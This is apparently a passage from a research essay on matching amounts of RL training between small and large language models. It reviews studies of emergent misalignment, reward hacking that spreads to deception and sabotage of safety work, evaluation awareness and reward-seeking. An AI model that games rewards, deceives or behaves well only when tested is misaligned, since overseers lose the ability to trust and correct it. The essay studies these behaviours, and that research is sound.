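| 10% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.51 nats |

With basic updates, reaching 50% takes about 750 times as long from a base rate of 0.01% as from 10%, but requires only about eight times as much KL. The times are 5,009/Δ and 6.6/Δ, so their ratio is the same for every Δ.

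Suppose RL raises the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 50% in a large model, while a miniature starts at 0.01%. After the same number of steps at the same learning rate, the miniature would still be at 0.01%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that this kind of RL doesn't encourage the behaviour. If the miniature were instead trained to the large model's KL of 0.51 nats, it would reach about 9%. That is also too low, but the researcher would see the behaviour growing.

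The reward gap Δ can also change with model size. Geodesic, an alignment research group, uses a similar model in which cheating always earns a reward of 1, while honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the AI can solve 80% of the tasks, so the gap is 0.2. A miniature that can solve only 20% of the tasks honestly has a gap of 0.8. With the same low base rate of cheating, it would need a quarter as many steps as the larger AI to start cheating. If its base rate were ten times lower, it would need about 2.5 times as many steps as the larger AI. Matching steps could therefore exaggerate or understate the effect of RL, depending on which difference is larger.

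The number of steps can determine which solution a researcher sees. In Geodesic's simulations, a policy that rarely cheated at the start of training learned the honest solution first, then switched to cheating as training continued. If two models are stopped at the same step, one could still be honest while the other has already switched. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and don't prove that language models behave the same way.

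### What normalisation and Adam change

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when successes are rare, so the division enlarges the updates. In the idealised calculation, this reduces the gap between base rates of 0.01% and 10% from a factor of 750 to about 37.

But that calculation assumes unlimited samples. In groups of 16 answers, a behaviour with a base rate of 0.01% is missing from 99.8% of groups, and those groups provide no signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tested the formula for the share of such groups in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, and the formula's predictions were almost perfect. If we average the normalised update over groups of 16, the times become about 1,300 and 2.9, so the rare behaviour still takes about 450 times longer.

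Khatri and colleagues found little difference in pass rate between normalising rewards within each group, across the batch, and not at all. This doesn't show what happens to rare dispositions, because they measured average success on maths problems. They also used AdamW, which largely cancels any change in the overall size of the gradients.

Adam could in principle help rare behaviours much more. If it received the exact gradient, it would move each logit by the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient was. The rare behaviour would then take only about four times as many steps as the common one.

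In practice, most batches contain no example of a behaviour this rare. If only a fraction f of steps provide a signal, Adam moves the logits at about √f of full speed. With 768 episodes per batch and a base rate of 0.01%, f is about 7%, so learning begins at about a quarter of full speed. More importantly, a language model doesn't have separate weights for each behaviour. Adam scales each weight's updates according to all the training signals that affect it, so common behaviours largely set the scale, and a rare one may contribute very little to each step. The penalty for a low base rate is probably between the factors of 4 and 750, and nobody can calculate it in advance for a real model.

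### Equal steps from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems. Every run had a learning rate of 10^-6 and a batch size of 512, so models trained on the same amount of data had also taken the same number of steps.

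Their outcome L is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. Over the main part of training, they describe it as

log L = −k(N) log D + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N0/N).

D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) determines how quickly errors fall and levels off at K for very large models. One fit for the base models gives K = 0.135 and N0 = 11.5 billion. According to this fit, taking ten times as many steps reduces errors by 1.3% at 0.5 billion parameters, 11% at 7 billion and 24% at 72 billion. A similar fit for Llama 3 models implies reductions of 1.5% at 1 billion parameters and 16% at 70 billion.

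So equal numbers of steps don't produce equal gains in maths. The shared learning rate may explain part of this. The largest Qwen model's layers are about nine times as wide as the smallest one's, so by the reasoning behind µP, each step would have changed the largest model's output more. The smallest model also solved few problems even after training (7%, compared with 61% for the largest), so it had fewer successes to learn from. Either way, a researcher who reused the large run's step count and learning rate on a very small model would see far less improvement than in the large run.

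An alternative fit is more favorable to the step rule. Tan and colleagues also described each learning curve by the total improvement available and the amount of data the model needed to achieve half of it. The total improvement ranged from 7 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 33 for the 32-billion one. But the halfway point stayed between about 3,600 and 5,900 samples for models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend. Equal steps might therefore bring models of different sizes to the same stage of learning, even though they improve by different amounts. The evidence is tentative, because the fits use only the first 30% of each run and the published values leave out the two smallest models. Equal data would have the same effect here, since the batch size never changed.

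Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of problems, those trained with 32 answers per problem had lower errors than those trained with 4, 8 or 16. Equal steps therefore didn't give equal results, even for copies of the same model. Larger groups don't always help, though. In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 40% of the problems in one maths benchmark after training with groups of 4 answers, compared with 31% for groups of 16.

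### More steps or more answers

Cheng and colleagues directly tested whether the number of steps matters more than the number of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on easy problems, which it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and hard ones, which it solved at most 6% of the time. For a given total number of answers, they varied how many the model wrote to each problem at each step, so more answers per problem meant fewer steps.

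The paper's single-problem theory favours more gradient steps, but in its experiments, the best results came from sampling more answers per problem as the total budget grew, up to 512 on the easy set and fewer on the hard one. More answers per problem also gave better results at high budgets with Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, although the best number varied.

Larger groups may help because they give a more accurate average reward to compare each answer with. The researchers tested this by generating 256 answers per problem, calculating the average reward from all of them, and training on only 64. This worked about as well as generating only 64 and less well than training on all 256, so the gain came mainly from training on more answers.

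Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure of the theory to interference between problems. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that improves its performance on one can reduce it on another. When the total number of answers was held fixed, a model trained with 8 answers per problem ended up solving some easy problems almost always and others almost never. With 128 answers per problem and fewer steps, it improved more evenly. The larger groups also left fewer hard problems completely unsolved.

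These experiments measured only success at maths, but uneven progress could also affect the model's dispositions. A run that leaves many problems unsolved gives the model more chances to learn to cheat. A researcher who matches gradient steps should therefore also use the same number of answers per problem as in the large run, and check that the small run leaves a similar share of problems unsolved.

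## The case for fixing the amount of RL data

A model can learn which behaviour earns rewards only by trying it, so the number of attempts limits what RL can teach. Suppose half of a model's answers succeed, half flatter the user, and flattery is one percentage point more common among the successes than among the failures. In a sample of n answers, chance typically shifts that difference by about 1/√n. The ratio rule gives the miniature 26,000 episodes, so the typical shift is 0.6 points and the link between flattery and reward is hard to distinguish from noise. The large run has 8.2 million episodes, which reduces the typical shift to 0.03 points and makes the link easy to detect.

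A miniature with too few episodes could therefore miss a disposition that the rewards favour only slightly. Raising the learning rate wouldn't help, because it would amplify the noise along with the signal. Since the calculation doesn't involve model size, the number of episodes is a natural quantity to hold fixed.

### Four counts of the same data

The "amount of RL data" can mean the tokens a model generates, its episodes, the distinct tasks it attempts, or the information in its rewards. The table gives all four for the large run and for the miniature with the same compute ratio, assuming that each model writes 16 answers to each task and never returns to it.

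| Count | Large run | Miniature |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 66 billion | 13 million |
| Episodes | 8.2 million | 26,000 |
| Distinct tasks | 512,000 | 1,600 |
| Reward information, at most | 1 megabyte | 3 kilobytes |

The number of episodes and the number of distinct tasks can differ much more in real runs. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-compute fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That makes 5.3 million episodes but at most 333,000 distinct tasks, since some questions may have been repeated.

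### At most one bit per episode

A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an answer succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An episode's result carries at most 1 bit, when p is 50%. It carries 0.47 bits when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%, because the result is then usually predictable. The large run's 8.2 million episodes therefore carry at most 8.2 million bits, or about 1 megabyte. The miniature's 26,000 episodes carry at most 3 kilobytes, or about 270 bytes if only 1% of its answers succeed.

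The same number of episodes can therefore provide different amounts of information. If the large model succeeds half the time and the miniature once in 100 attempts, the miniature needs about 12 episodes to get as much reward information as the large model gets from one. Giving the miniature easier problems would remove this difference, just as it would remove the difference in minimum KL.

Thinking Machines explains why the thousands of tokens in an episode don't raise the limit. The update from one episode is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by the answer's advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and the text it has just written, so new information about what earns a reward can enter only through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, whatever the size of the model. Normalising rewards within a group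 doesn't add information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that k pass-or-fail answers to one prompt carry at most k bits in total.

This is a reason to count episodes rather than tokens, since a longer answer still gets only one reward. The token rule gives the miniature 131 million episodes, with up to 16 times as much reward information as the large run. But the one-bit limit applies only to policy-gradient methods with pass-or-fail rewards. Graded scores can carry more information, and an algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment could learn much more from each episode.

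The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each pretraining token provides up to 16 bits of information at first, and about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can predict much of the text. It estimates that RL provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems, and less than 1 bit per million tokens on tasks that take a person hours.

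At 3 bits per token, the large model's pretraining data contain 3.8 terabytes of information, about 3.7 million times as much as its rewards. For the ratio-matched miniature, the factor is only about 230,000. Matching compute therefore gives the miniature a 16 times larger share of its information from RL, because its episodes are 16 times shorter.

### Models built mostly by imitation

These figures support the broader claim that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning pretraining and SFT. On this view, RL could use half of the compute and still supply only around 0.01% of the information. Current models' written reasoning is further evidence, because most of it is still readable even though rewards usually depend only on the final result and so do little to encourage readable language.

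Another way to make the argument is to count "bits of selection", the number of times training doubles the probability of success. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10^100 chance of writing a particular 20-token answer. If pretraining raises this to 1 in 1,000 and RL then raises it to 90%, pretraining has supplied about 322 bits and RL about 10.

Those 10 bits, however, are the logarithm of how much more likely success has become, which is close to the minimum KL divergence needed for that improvement. They don't measure the amount of RL data, so this version of the argument supports matching KL rather than the number of episodes.

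The claim matters for dispositions because imitation and RL may affect them differently. Imitation gives a model human habits, good and bad, while RL reinforces whatever scores well. More RL would then dilute the decent habits learned from human text. If models already exploit faulty tests when so little of their information comes from RL, much more RL could make their behavior considerably worse.

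This argument is about relative amounts, though. If dilution depends on how much information comes from RL compared with pretraining, the researcher should match that ratio, not the absolute amount of RL data. This would be a new ratio rule that depends on relative data sizes, similarly to the elasticity theorem.

A related proposal is to compare the number of distinct tasks in each stage, counting each predicted token in pretraining and each episode in RL as one task. If episodes are 1,000 tokens long, RL would have to make up 99.9% of training tokens for the two stages to shape the model equally. By this count, the large run has 1.2 million pretraining tasks for each RL task. A miniature with the same proportion would get about 1,600 episodes, or 26 steps of 64, which is far less RL than it would get under any other rule that fixes an amount in advance.

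This proposal counts sixteen attempts at one problem as sixteen tasks, so its tasks aren't distinct. It also assumes that predicting one more word shapes a model as much as feedback on whether a long piece of work succeeded. That seems unlikely, given how differently models behave after a comparatively small amount of post-training.

### Why a few bits can do so much

RL's success needs explaining if it provides so little information. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative, points out that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well, even though it provides a target at every token.

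Millidge suggests that the few bits of information RL provides all concern success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to that task. A few bits are enough when the base model is already close to succeeding, but not to teach a model language from scratch, so he agrees that RL needs a strong base model. He also notes that a small change to a large model's weights can greatly change its policy.

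Millidge assumes for the sake of argument that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. But the dispositions that worry people often develop because the reward measures something else. When a faulty test passes a cheating answer, the reward targets cheating as precisely as an accurate reward would target the intended behavior.

Experiments with LoRA show that a model may need to store very little during RL. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits of information. Training the smallest LoRA, which has 3 million parameters, reached the same peak reward as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

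Morris and colleagues went much further. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 8,523 hard maths problems, with eight answers to each problem on each of three passes. The rewards for those answers carry at most about 26 kilobytes of information. Training only 196 parameters raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trainable. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters take up less than a kilobyte. Storing less than a thirtieth of the maximum reward information was therefore enough to achieve 87% of the gain from training all the weights, which suggests that the maximum is a poor guide to how much a model learns.

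Their results also allow a rough comparison of two model sizes trained on the same number of episodes.

| Model | Parameters trained | Score before | Score after | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 29% |
| 3 billion | All | 32.7% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 13 | 40.3% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 7 billion | All | 40.3% | 55.2% | 100% |

When all the weights were trainable, the two models gained almost the same number of points (15.3 and 14.9), as the data rule would predict. When only a handful of parameters were trainable, the larger model gained more than twice as much as the smaller one, so the same amount of stored information had a larger effect on it.

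The agreement under full training is weak support, because those figures come from an earlier study and cover only two sizes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths gained 22.3 points under full training, so even models of the same size can respond differently to the same data. Tan and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes and also found unequal gains from equal data. All these experiments measured skill at maths, and none shows how many episodes it takes to change a disposition.

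### Goals may take few bits to specify

The main objection to measuring RL in bits is that some bits matter far more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is factual detail, such as which river runs through which town, which has almost no bearing on whether the model is safe. A goal such as making the tests pass by any means takes very few bits to specify but could affect nearly everything the model does.

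If so, the miniature's 3 kilobytes and the large run's megabyte could both be far more than enough to give a model a new goal. We then couldn't use the 300-fold difference between them to tell which model had acquired it. This is plausible because such small updates have worked in maths, although a disposition could be harder to change than a score on maths problems.

Proponents of the imitation view reply that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A pretrained model might continue "It's raining" with a plan to fetch an umbrella, which already resembles pursuing a goal. Once the model can use tools, the same prediction can lead to action. This is a good reason not to dismiss pretraining as only a source of knowledge. But these proponents also accept that nobody can calculate from first principles how quickly RL dilutes a model's earlier good behaviour. Researchers therefore can't work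 out how much RL the scaled-down version needs by counting bits.

Another objection is that a single reward affects every token of the answer, including wording that did not contribute to its success. Morris and colleagues argue that the effects on irrelevant wording cancel out over repeated sampling, because such wording is as common in failed answers as in successful ones. But in a short run they cancel only partly, and the model can pick up habits by chance. A researcher with few episodes should therefore repeat the experiment with several random seeds before attributing a new habit to the reward.

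A model can change a great deal without any reward information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model using only a term that encourages varied output. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 27.4 percentage points. The limit of one bit per episode restricts only what a model can learn about the reward. A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the model's behaviour can change, at least on the prompts used to measure it.

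### One problem and a million attempts

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues separates the number of distinct tasks from the number of episodes. They compared two copies of a Qwen model, one trained on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail and the other trained on 1,209 problems. Each batch for the first copy contained the sail problem 128 times, and the model wrote eight answers each time, for a total of 1,024 episodes per step.

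Training on one well-chosen problem raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to a best of 73.6%, and so did training on all 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All (2026)* reports that training on a single maths problem can also improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. At least for these skills, the number of distinct tasks is a poor measure of how much RL a model has had.

The number of attempts was still large. The model didn't overfit the sail problem until after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million episodes. By then, its reasoning on that problem mixed correct working with a jumble of languages, while its answers to the test problems remained readable and mostly correct.

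Its success rate on the sail problem was close to 100% before step 100, and each reward after that carried very little information. Yet its average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Counting episodes would have included this later training, most of which a count of reward bits would have missed.

The base model could already do most of the steps in the sail problem. Wang and colleagues also found that part of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers, whether the model was trained on one problem or many. RL therefore seems to have drawn out abilities the model already had, which may require less varied data than teaching new ones.

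Task variety could matter more for dispositions. If a model trains on only one problem and that problem's checker has no flaw, the model can't earn reward by cheating, however many times it tries. A miniature with the right number of episodes but too few kinds of task might never encounter the situations that changed the large model.

### Repeating tasks and replaying episodes

To match the large run's 8.2 million episodes, a small laboratory would probably have to reuse the same tasks many times. Tan and colleagues tested this by holding the total amount of training data fixed while drawing it from smaller and smaller sets of maths problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly change the error rate on held-out problems, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. If each problem were used 25 times, with 16 answers each time, 8.2 million episodes would require about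 20,000 problems.

Pretraining seems to benefit from fewer passes over the same data than RL does. *Train Smarter, Not Longer (2026)* cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after roughly four passes over the same text, although one model improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text. RL can probably use more passes because the model writes new answers each time and receives new rewards for them.

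Replaying an old episode updates the weights again but adds no new information about what earns a reward, because neither the answer nor its reward has changed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs (2026)* explains that most RL for language models avoids replay by discarding answers after a few gradient steps.

Simple replay can make training worse. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, filling a fixed share of each batch with answers from the previous step. The model learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. Millidge suggests that pretraining leaves language models so finely tuned that training on even slightly outdated answers can damage them.

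More selective replay works better. Tian and colleagues limited the age of the episodes and adjusted the mixture of old and new, which let their system process training data up to 2.06 times as fast with similar or better performance. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept all the fresh answers in each batch, added stored ones with large advantages, and discarded stored answers that were too old. This beat ordinary GRPO and simple replay on five maths benchmarks at three model sizes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives episodes a lower priority as they age.

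A replayed episode therefore has some value but isn't equivalent to a new one. If the small run replays episodes and the large run doesn't, the researcher can match the number of episodes generated or the number trained on, counting repeats, but not both.

These replay experiments measured performance and training speed, but replay could also affect dispositions. Suppose a model cheats successfully in one of 16 answers and the other 15 fail. The cheating answer has an advantage of +3.9, so a method that favours large advantages would probably replay it. The miniature could then learn to cheat after fewer fresh episodes than a large model that trains on each answer once.

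## Whether dispositions follow the amount of training or what is rewarded

None of the four rules depends on what the RL rewards. In principle they don't have to, because the small and large models are supposed to train with the same reward. But the rules are useful only if dispositions change in an orderly way as the amount of RL grows under a fixed reward. Few studies have measured dispositions closely enough to check this, and some of the most informative used SFT instead of RL.

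### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

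The educational version is a problem for any rule based on amounts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar result, in which training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for that code. The number of examples is the same, and compute differs only because each prompt is a few words longer. KL divergence is the only candidate that could plausibly distinguish the two versions, because a base model is already fairly likely to write insecure code when the user requests it and so doesn't have to move as far.

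*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 test prompts that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after SFT on incorrect answers, but not after SFT on correct answers to the same questions.

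They also mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. The thresholds differed even though compute, steps and the amount of data were about the same in every mixture.

Wang and colleagues ran their RL experiments on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with another model as grader. One grader rewarded accurate answers and the other rewarded inaccurate ones, in insecure code and three kinds of advice. Models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on, as we would expect under all four rules. Rewards carry very little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify and may already be represented in the model.

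It is hard to tell from these runs how much training produces a given level of misalignment. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the researchers compared the latest checkpoint of each model that stayed below set limits on incoherence. This matched the models on coherence, and the main results don't relate misalignment to compute, KL, steps or episodes.

The starting model also mattered under RL. A version of o3-mini with no safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Under SFT, safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became. The researchers suspect that initial behaviour matters more when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in RL, which fits the earlier point about base rates.

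Reversing the change took little training. After GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on insecure code, 35 gradient steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of steps on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A model can lose a broad disposition in far fewer steps than a typical RL run contains, although the researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

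Different dispositions also seem to need different amounts of data. To build test models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 examples to instil sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and about 1,000 to instil reward hacking (earning rewards by exploiting flaws in how they are measured). Training made ten passes over the sycophancy data and five over the reward-hacking data, for totals of about 200 and 5,000 example presentations. These amounts were chosen to produce working examples of each disposition, so they aren't the minimum needed. For 70-billion-parameter models, the paper doubled the number of passes for both and lowered the learning rate.

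The form of the data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful text written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did.

### When cheating spreads

The studies above rewarded or demonstrated bad answers on purpose. Developers worry more about models that learn to cheat because the reward is faulty. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught models facts about reward hacks through further pretraining, then trained them with RL in hackable environments, where the models learned to hack.

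According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including by attempting to sabotage safety work. Framing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompts reduced this wider misalignment. As with insecure code, the same behaviour had different effects depending on how the prompt presented it.

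If misalignment rises with reward hacking, the number of training steps before it appears depends on how long the model takes to find a hack that works. A scaled-down model that finds one late, or never, could look safe after as many steps as the full-size model. It would be more informative to compare the two models at points in training where they hack equally often, and to measure sabotage or deception separately.

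Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding problems and got a different result. The trained model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Whether this counts as a change in disposition therefore depends on the test used.

A third experiment produced another pattern. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, quoted in a comment on Jan Betley's post *RL creates split personas* (2026), describes training an early RL snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then took harmful or deceptive actions when it believed they would earn a high reward. It seemed aligned where no reward or grading was apparent, and it showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment.

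All three groups had models learn to cheat, and the results ranged from broad sabotage to misbehaviour only where a reward was in view. The starting models, the hacks and what the models already knew about hacking all differed, and the amounts of training may have differed too. A researcher who matched only the amount of training would have no reason to expect the right outcome.

### Why onsets can be sudden

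The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) states that emergent misalignment often begins abruptly. It compares the training dynamics to grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples.

The earlier equation for how fast RL reinforces a behaviour predicts that, with basic updates, a behaviour whose frequency rises from 0.01% to 50% spends about 99% of that time below 1%. A researcher who tested the model at regular intervals would see almost none of the behaviour, then a jump.

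If a large run stopped just after such a jump, a miniature with 2% less training could show almost none of the behaviour, even if the two models followed identical curves. The four rules give such different amounts of RL that at most one or two of them would bring the miniature close to the same point on the curve.

A model can also change before its misalignment score jumps. Wang and colleagues identified a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a toxic persona feature. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was malicious, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Measuring such a feature in both models might show whether a small run was starting to produce the same disposition.

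### The same compute with different rewards

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI provide the cleanest comparison between the amount of training and what is rewarded. They replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mixture.

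The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health that its training data didn't include. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. In another run, the replacement data contained only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points.

The most useful comparison for the four rules is a run that kept the 5% of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of beneficial traits. The table compares each run with the baseline, correcting for the number of tests.

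| What the replaced 5% rewarded | Tests compared | Significant improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits, all subjects | 53 | 30 |
| Beneficial traits, health only | 19 | 14 |
| Beneficial traits, all subjects, smaller set of tests | 10 | 7 |
| General helpfulness, same conversations | 10 | 0 |

The runs in the last two rows had almost the same inputs, with equal compute and the same share of data replaced. Under the ratio, step and data rules, both runs would therefore count as having had the same RL, but only one clearly improved the model's dispositions. Their KL from the starting model may have differed, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't use KL to compare them.

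This experiment shows how closely a miniature must copy the reward. A small part of a large run could determine how honest the model becomes, even if most of the run is maths and coding. The experiment doesn't refute any of the rules, because the reward changed.

In the worked example, 5% of the large run's 8.2 million episodes is 410,000. In the miniature with the same compute ratio, 5% is only 1,300 episodes, or about three in each batch of 64. With so few, chance typically shifts the measured link between a common habit and the reward by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in the large run. A miniature could therefore match the total amount of RL and the mixture but still have too few of the episodes that matter.

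Refusals may explain some of these gains, since the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2% for the baseline. They don't explain all of the gains, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only requests that neither model refused. The gains were also smaller where the prompts were most realistic. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests based on real user traffic, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37.

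### What grows during a run

One possible reason for smaller gains on realistic prompts is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run. This large change in behaviour requires little KL divergence, since the formula for a shift in rates gives a minimum of only 0.31 nats per answer.

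*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides another example of a disposition, or something close to one, growing with the amount of RL. According to Betley's post, the paper found that models became more likely to follow the grader's preferences as RL progressed. Its method compares the influence of one authority with that of another, such as the grader and the user, so it doesn't give an absolute level of reward-seeking to compare across model sizes.

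Results like these support the assumption that more RL brings more dispositional change, at least in some cases. But we can't use them to determine which quantity to hold fixed, because compute, gradient steps and episodes all rise together within a single run. Separating their effects requires several runs that vary one quantity while holding another fixed.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to compare a small model with a large one. A large model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, while a small model may not recognise the test. Their scores could then match even though their dispositions differ, or the reverse.

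### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues explain many of these results with the persona selection model. To predict text written by or about people, a model has to learn to imitate many characters during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the assistant that answers users. On this view, training a model to give a certain answer makes its assistant more like whichever character would give it.

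A model trained on the same insecure code generalises differently depending on whether the prompts asked for the security flaws, because someone who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who adds them on request is only following instructions. Similarly, a child praised for bullying learns something different from a child praised for playing a bully on stage.

A strict version of this idea treats training as Bayesian updating. Let M be a malicious character and A a decent one. After training on prompts x with answers y, the odds that the assistant is M are

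ln odds(M after) = ln odds(M before) + Σ ln [P(y|x, M) / P(y|x, A)].

Suppose the odds of M start at one in a million and M is twice as likely as A to produce each example. The probability of M is about 1% after 13 examples, 50% after 20 and 99% after 27. Roughly doubling the amount of training, from 13 examples to 27, therefore takes the model from almost entirely decent to almost entirely malicious, and further examples change very little. If the prompt asks for the bad behaviour, both characters are equally likely to produce it, so each term in the sum is zero and the odds don't change, however many examples there are.

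The same calculation explains why mixtures might have a threshold. If each bad example raises the log-odds of M by b and each good one lowers them by g, M becomes more likely only when the share of bad examples exceeds g/(b + g). A threshold of 25% implies that a bad example counts three times as much as a good one, and a threshold of 75% implies the reverse. More training makes the model worse above the threshold and better below it, so the amount of training determines the size of the change but not its direction, which depends on the content.

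In real training, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, even though the simple calculation implies that the malicious character should have become less likely. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Several findings do support the broader idea. The toxic persona feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it makes ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues also wrote the start of a passage of reasoning in which Claude Opus 4 was about to mention a secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI that its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded.

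If RL mostly selects among characters the model learned in pretraining, a small amount of RL might be enough, and a miniature that takes little compute could be informative. But the miniature would need to have learned the relevant characters. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the final assistant behave worse. A miniature trained on 2 billion tokens of simple text might contain no convincing scheming character for RL to select.

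The strict version also limits KL. If training only changes the probabilities of characters, the KL between the old and new answers can't exceed the KL between the old and new probabilities of the characters. Selecting a character with a prior probability of one in a million therefore adds at most ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats per answer, however long the answer is. The 8,000-token answer in the earlier example had a KL of 80 nats, so selecting such a character couldn't explain all of it. The rest might come from a change of style or from behavior that no character in the pretraining text would show.

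### Strategies no character had

On the rival view, strong RL can go beyond what pretraining provides, because it reinforces whatever earns rewards, whether or not any person or fictional character would behave that way. RL can do this in principle, since randomly initialised networks have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples. Marks and colleagues expect scaling up post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character.

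If RL only made a model more like one helpful person and less like another, its written reasoning should stay roughly human. Under enough RL, however, the reasoning can become harder to read, which is some evidence that RL does more than this. This happened in the model trained only on the sail problem, but not when it worked on other problems, so the strange behaviour did not spread to everything the model did.

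Evidence on whether models can learn new abilities after pretraining is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new skills. The second result complicates scaled-down experiments, because a small model may have to learn through RL abilities that a large model already has and RL only needs to select.

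The version of Claude trained on many reward hacks could support either view. Few characters in ordinary text care most about the reward for the current task. But people who sit exams write what the examiner wants to see, so a model could have learned a rough version of this character from human text.

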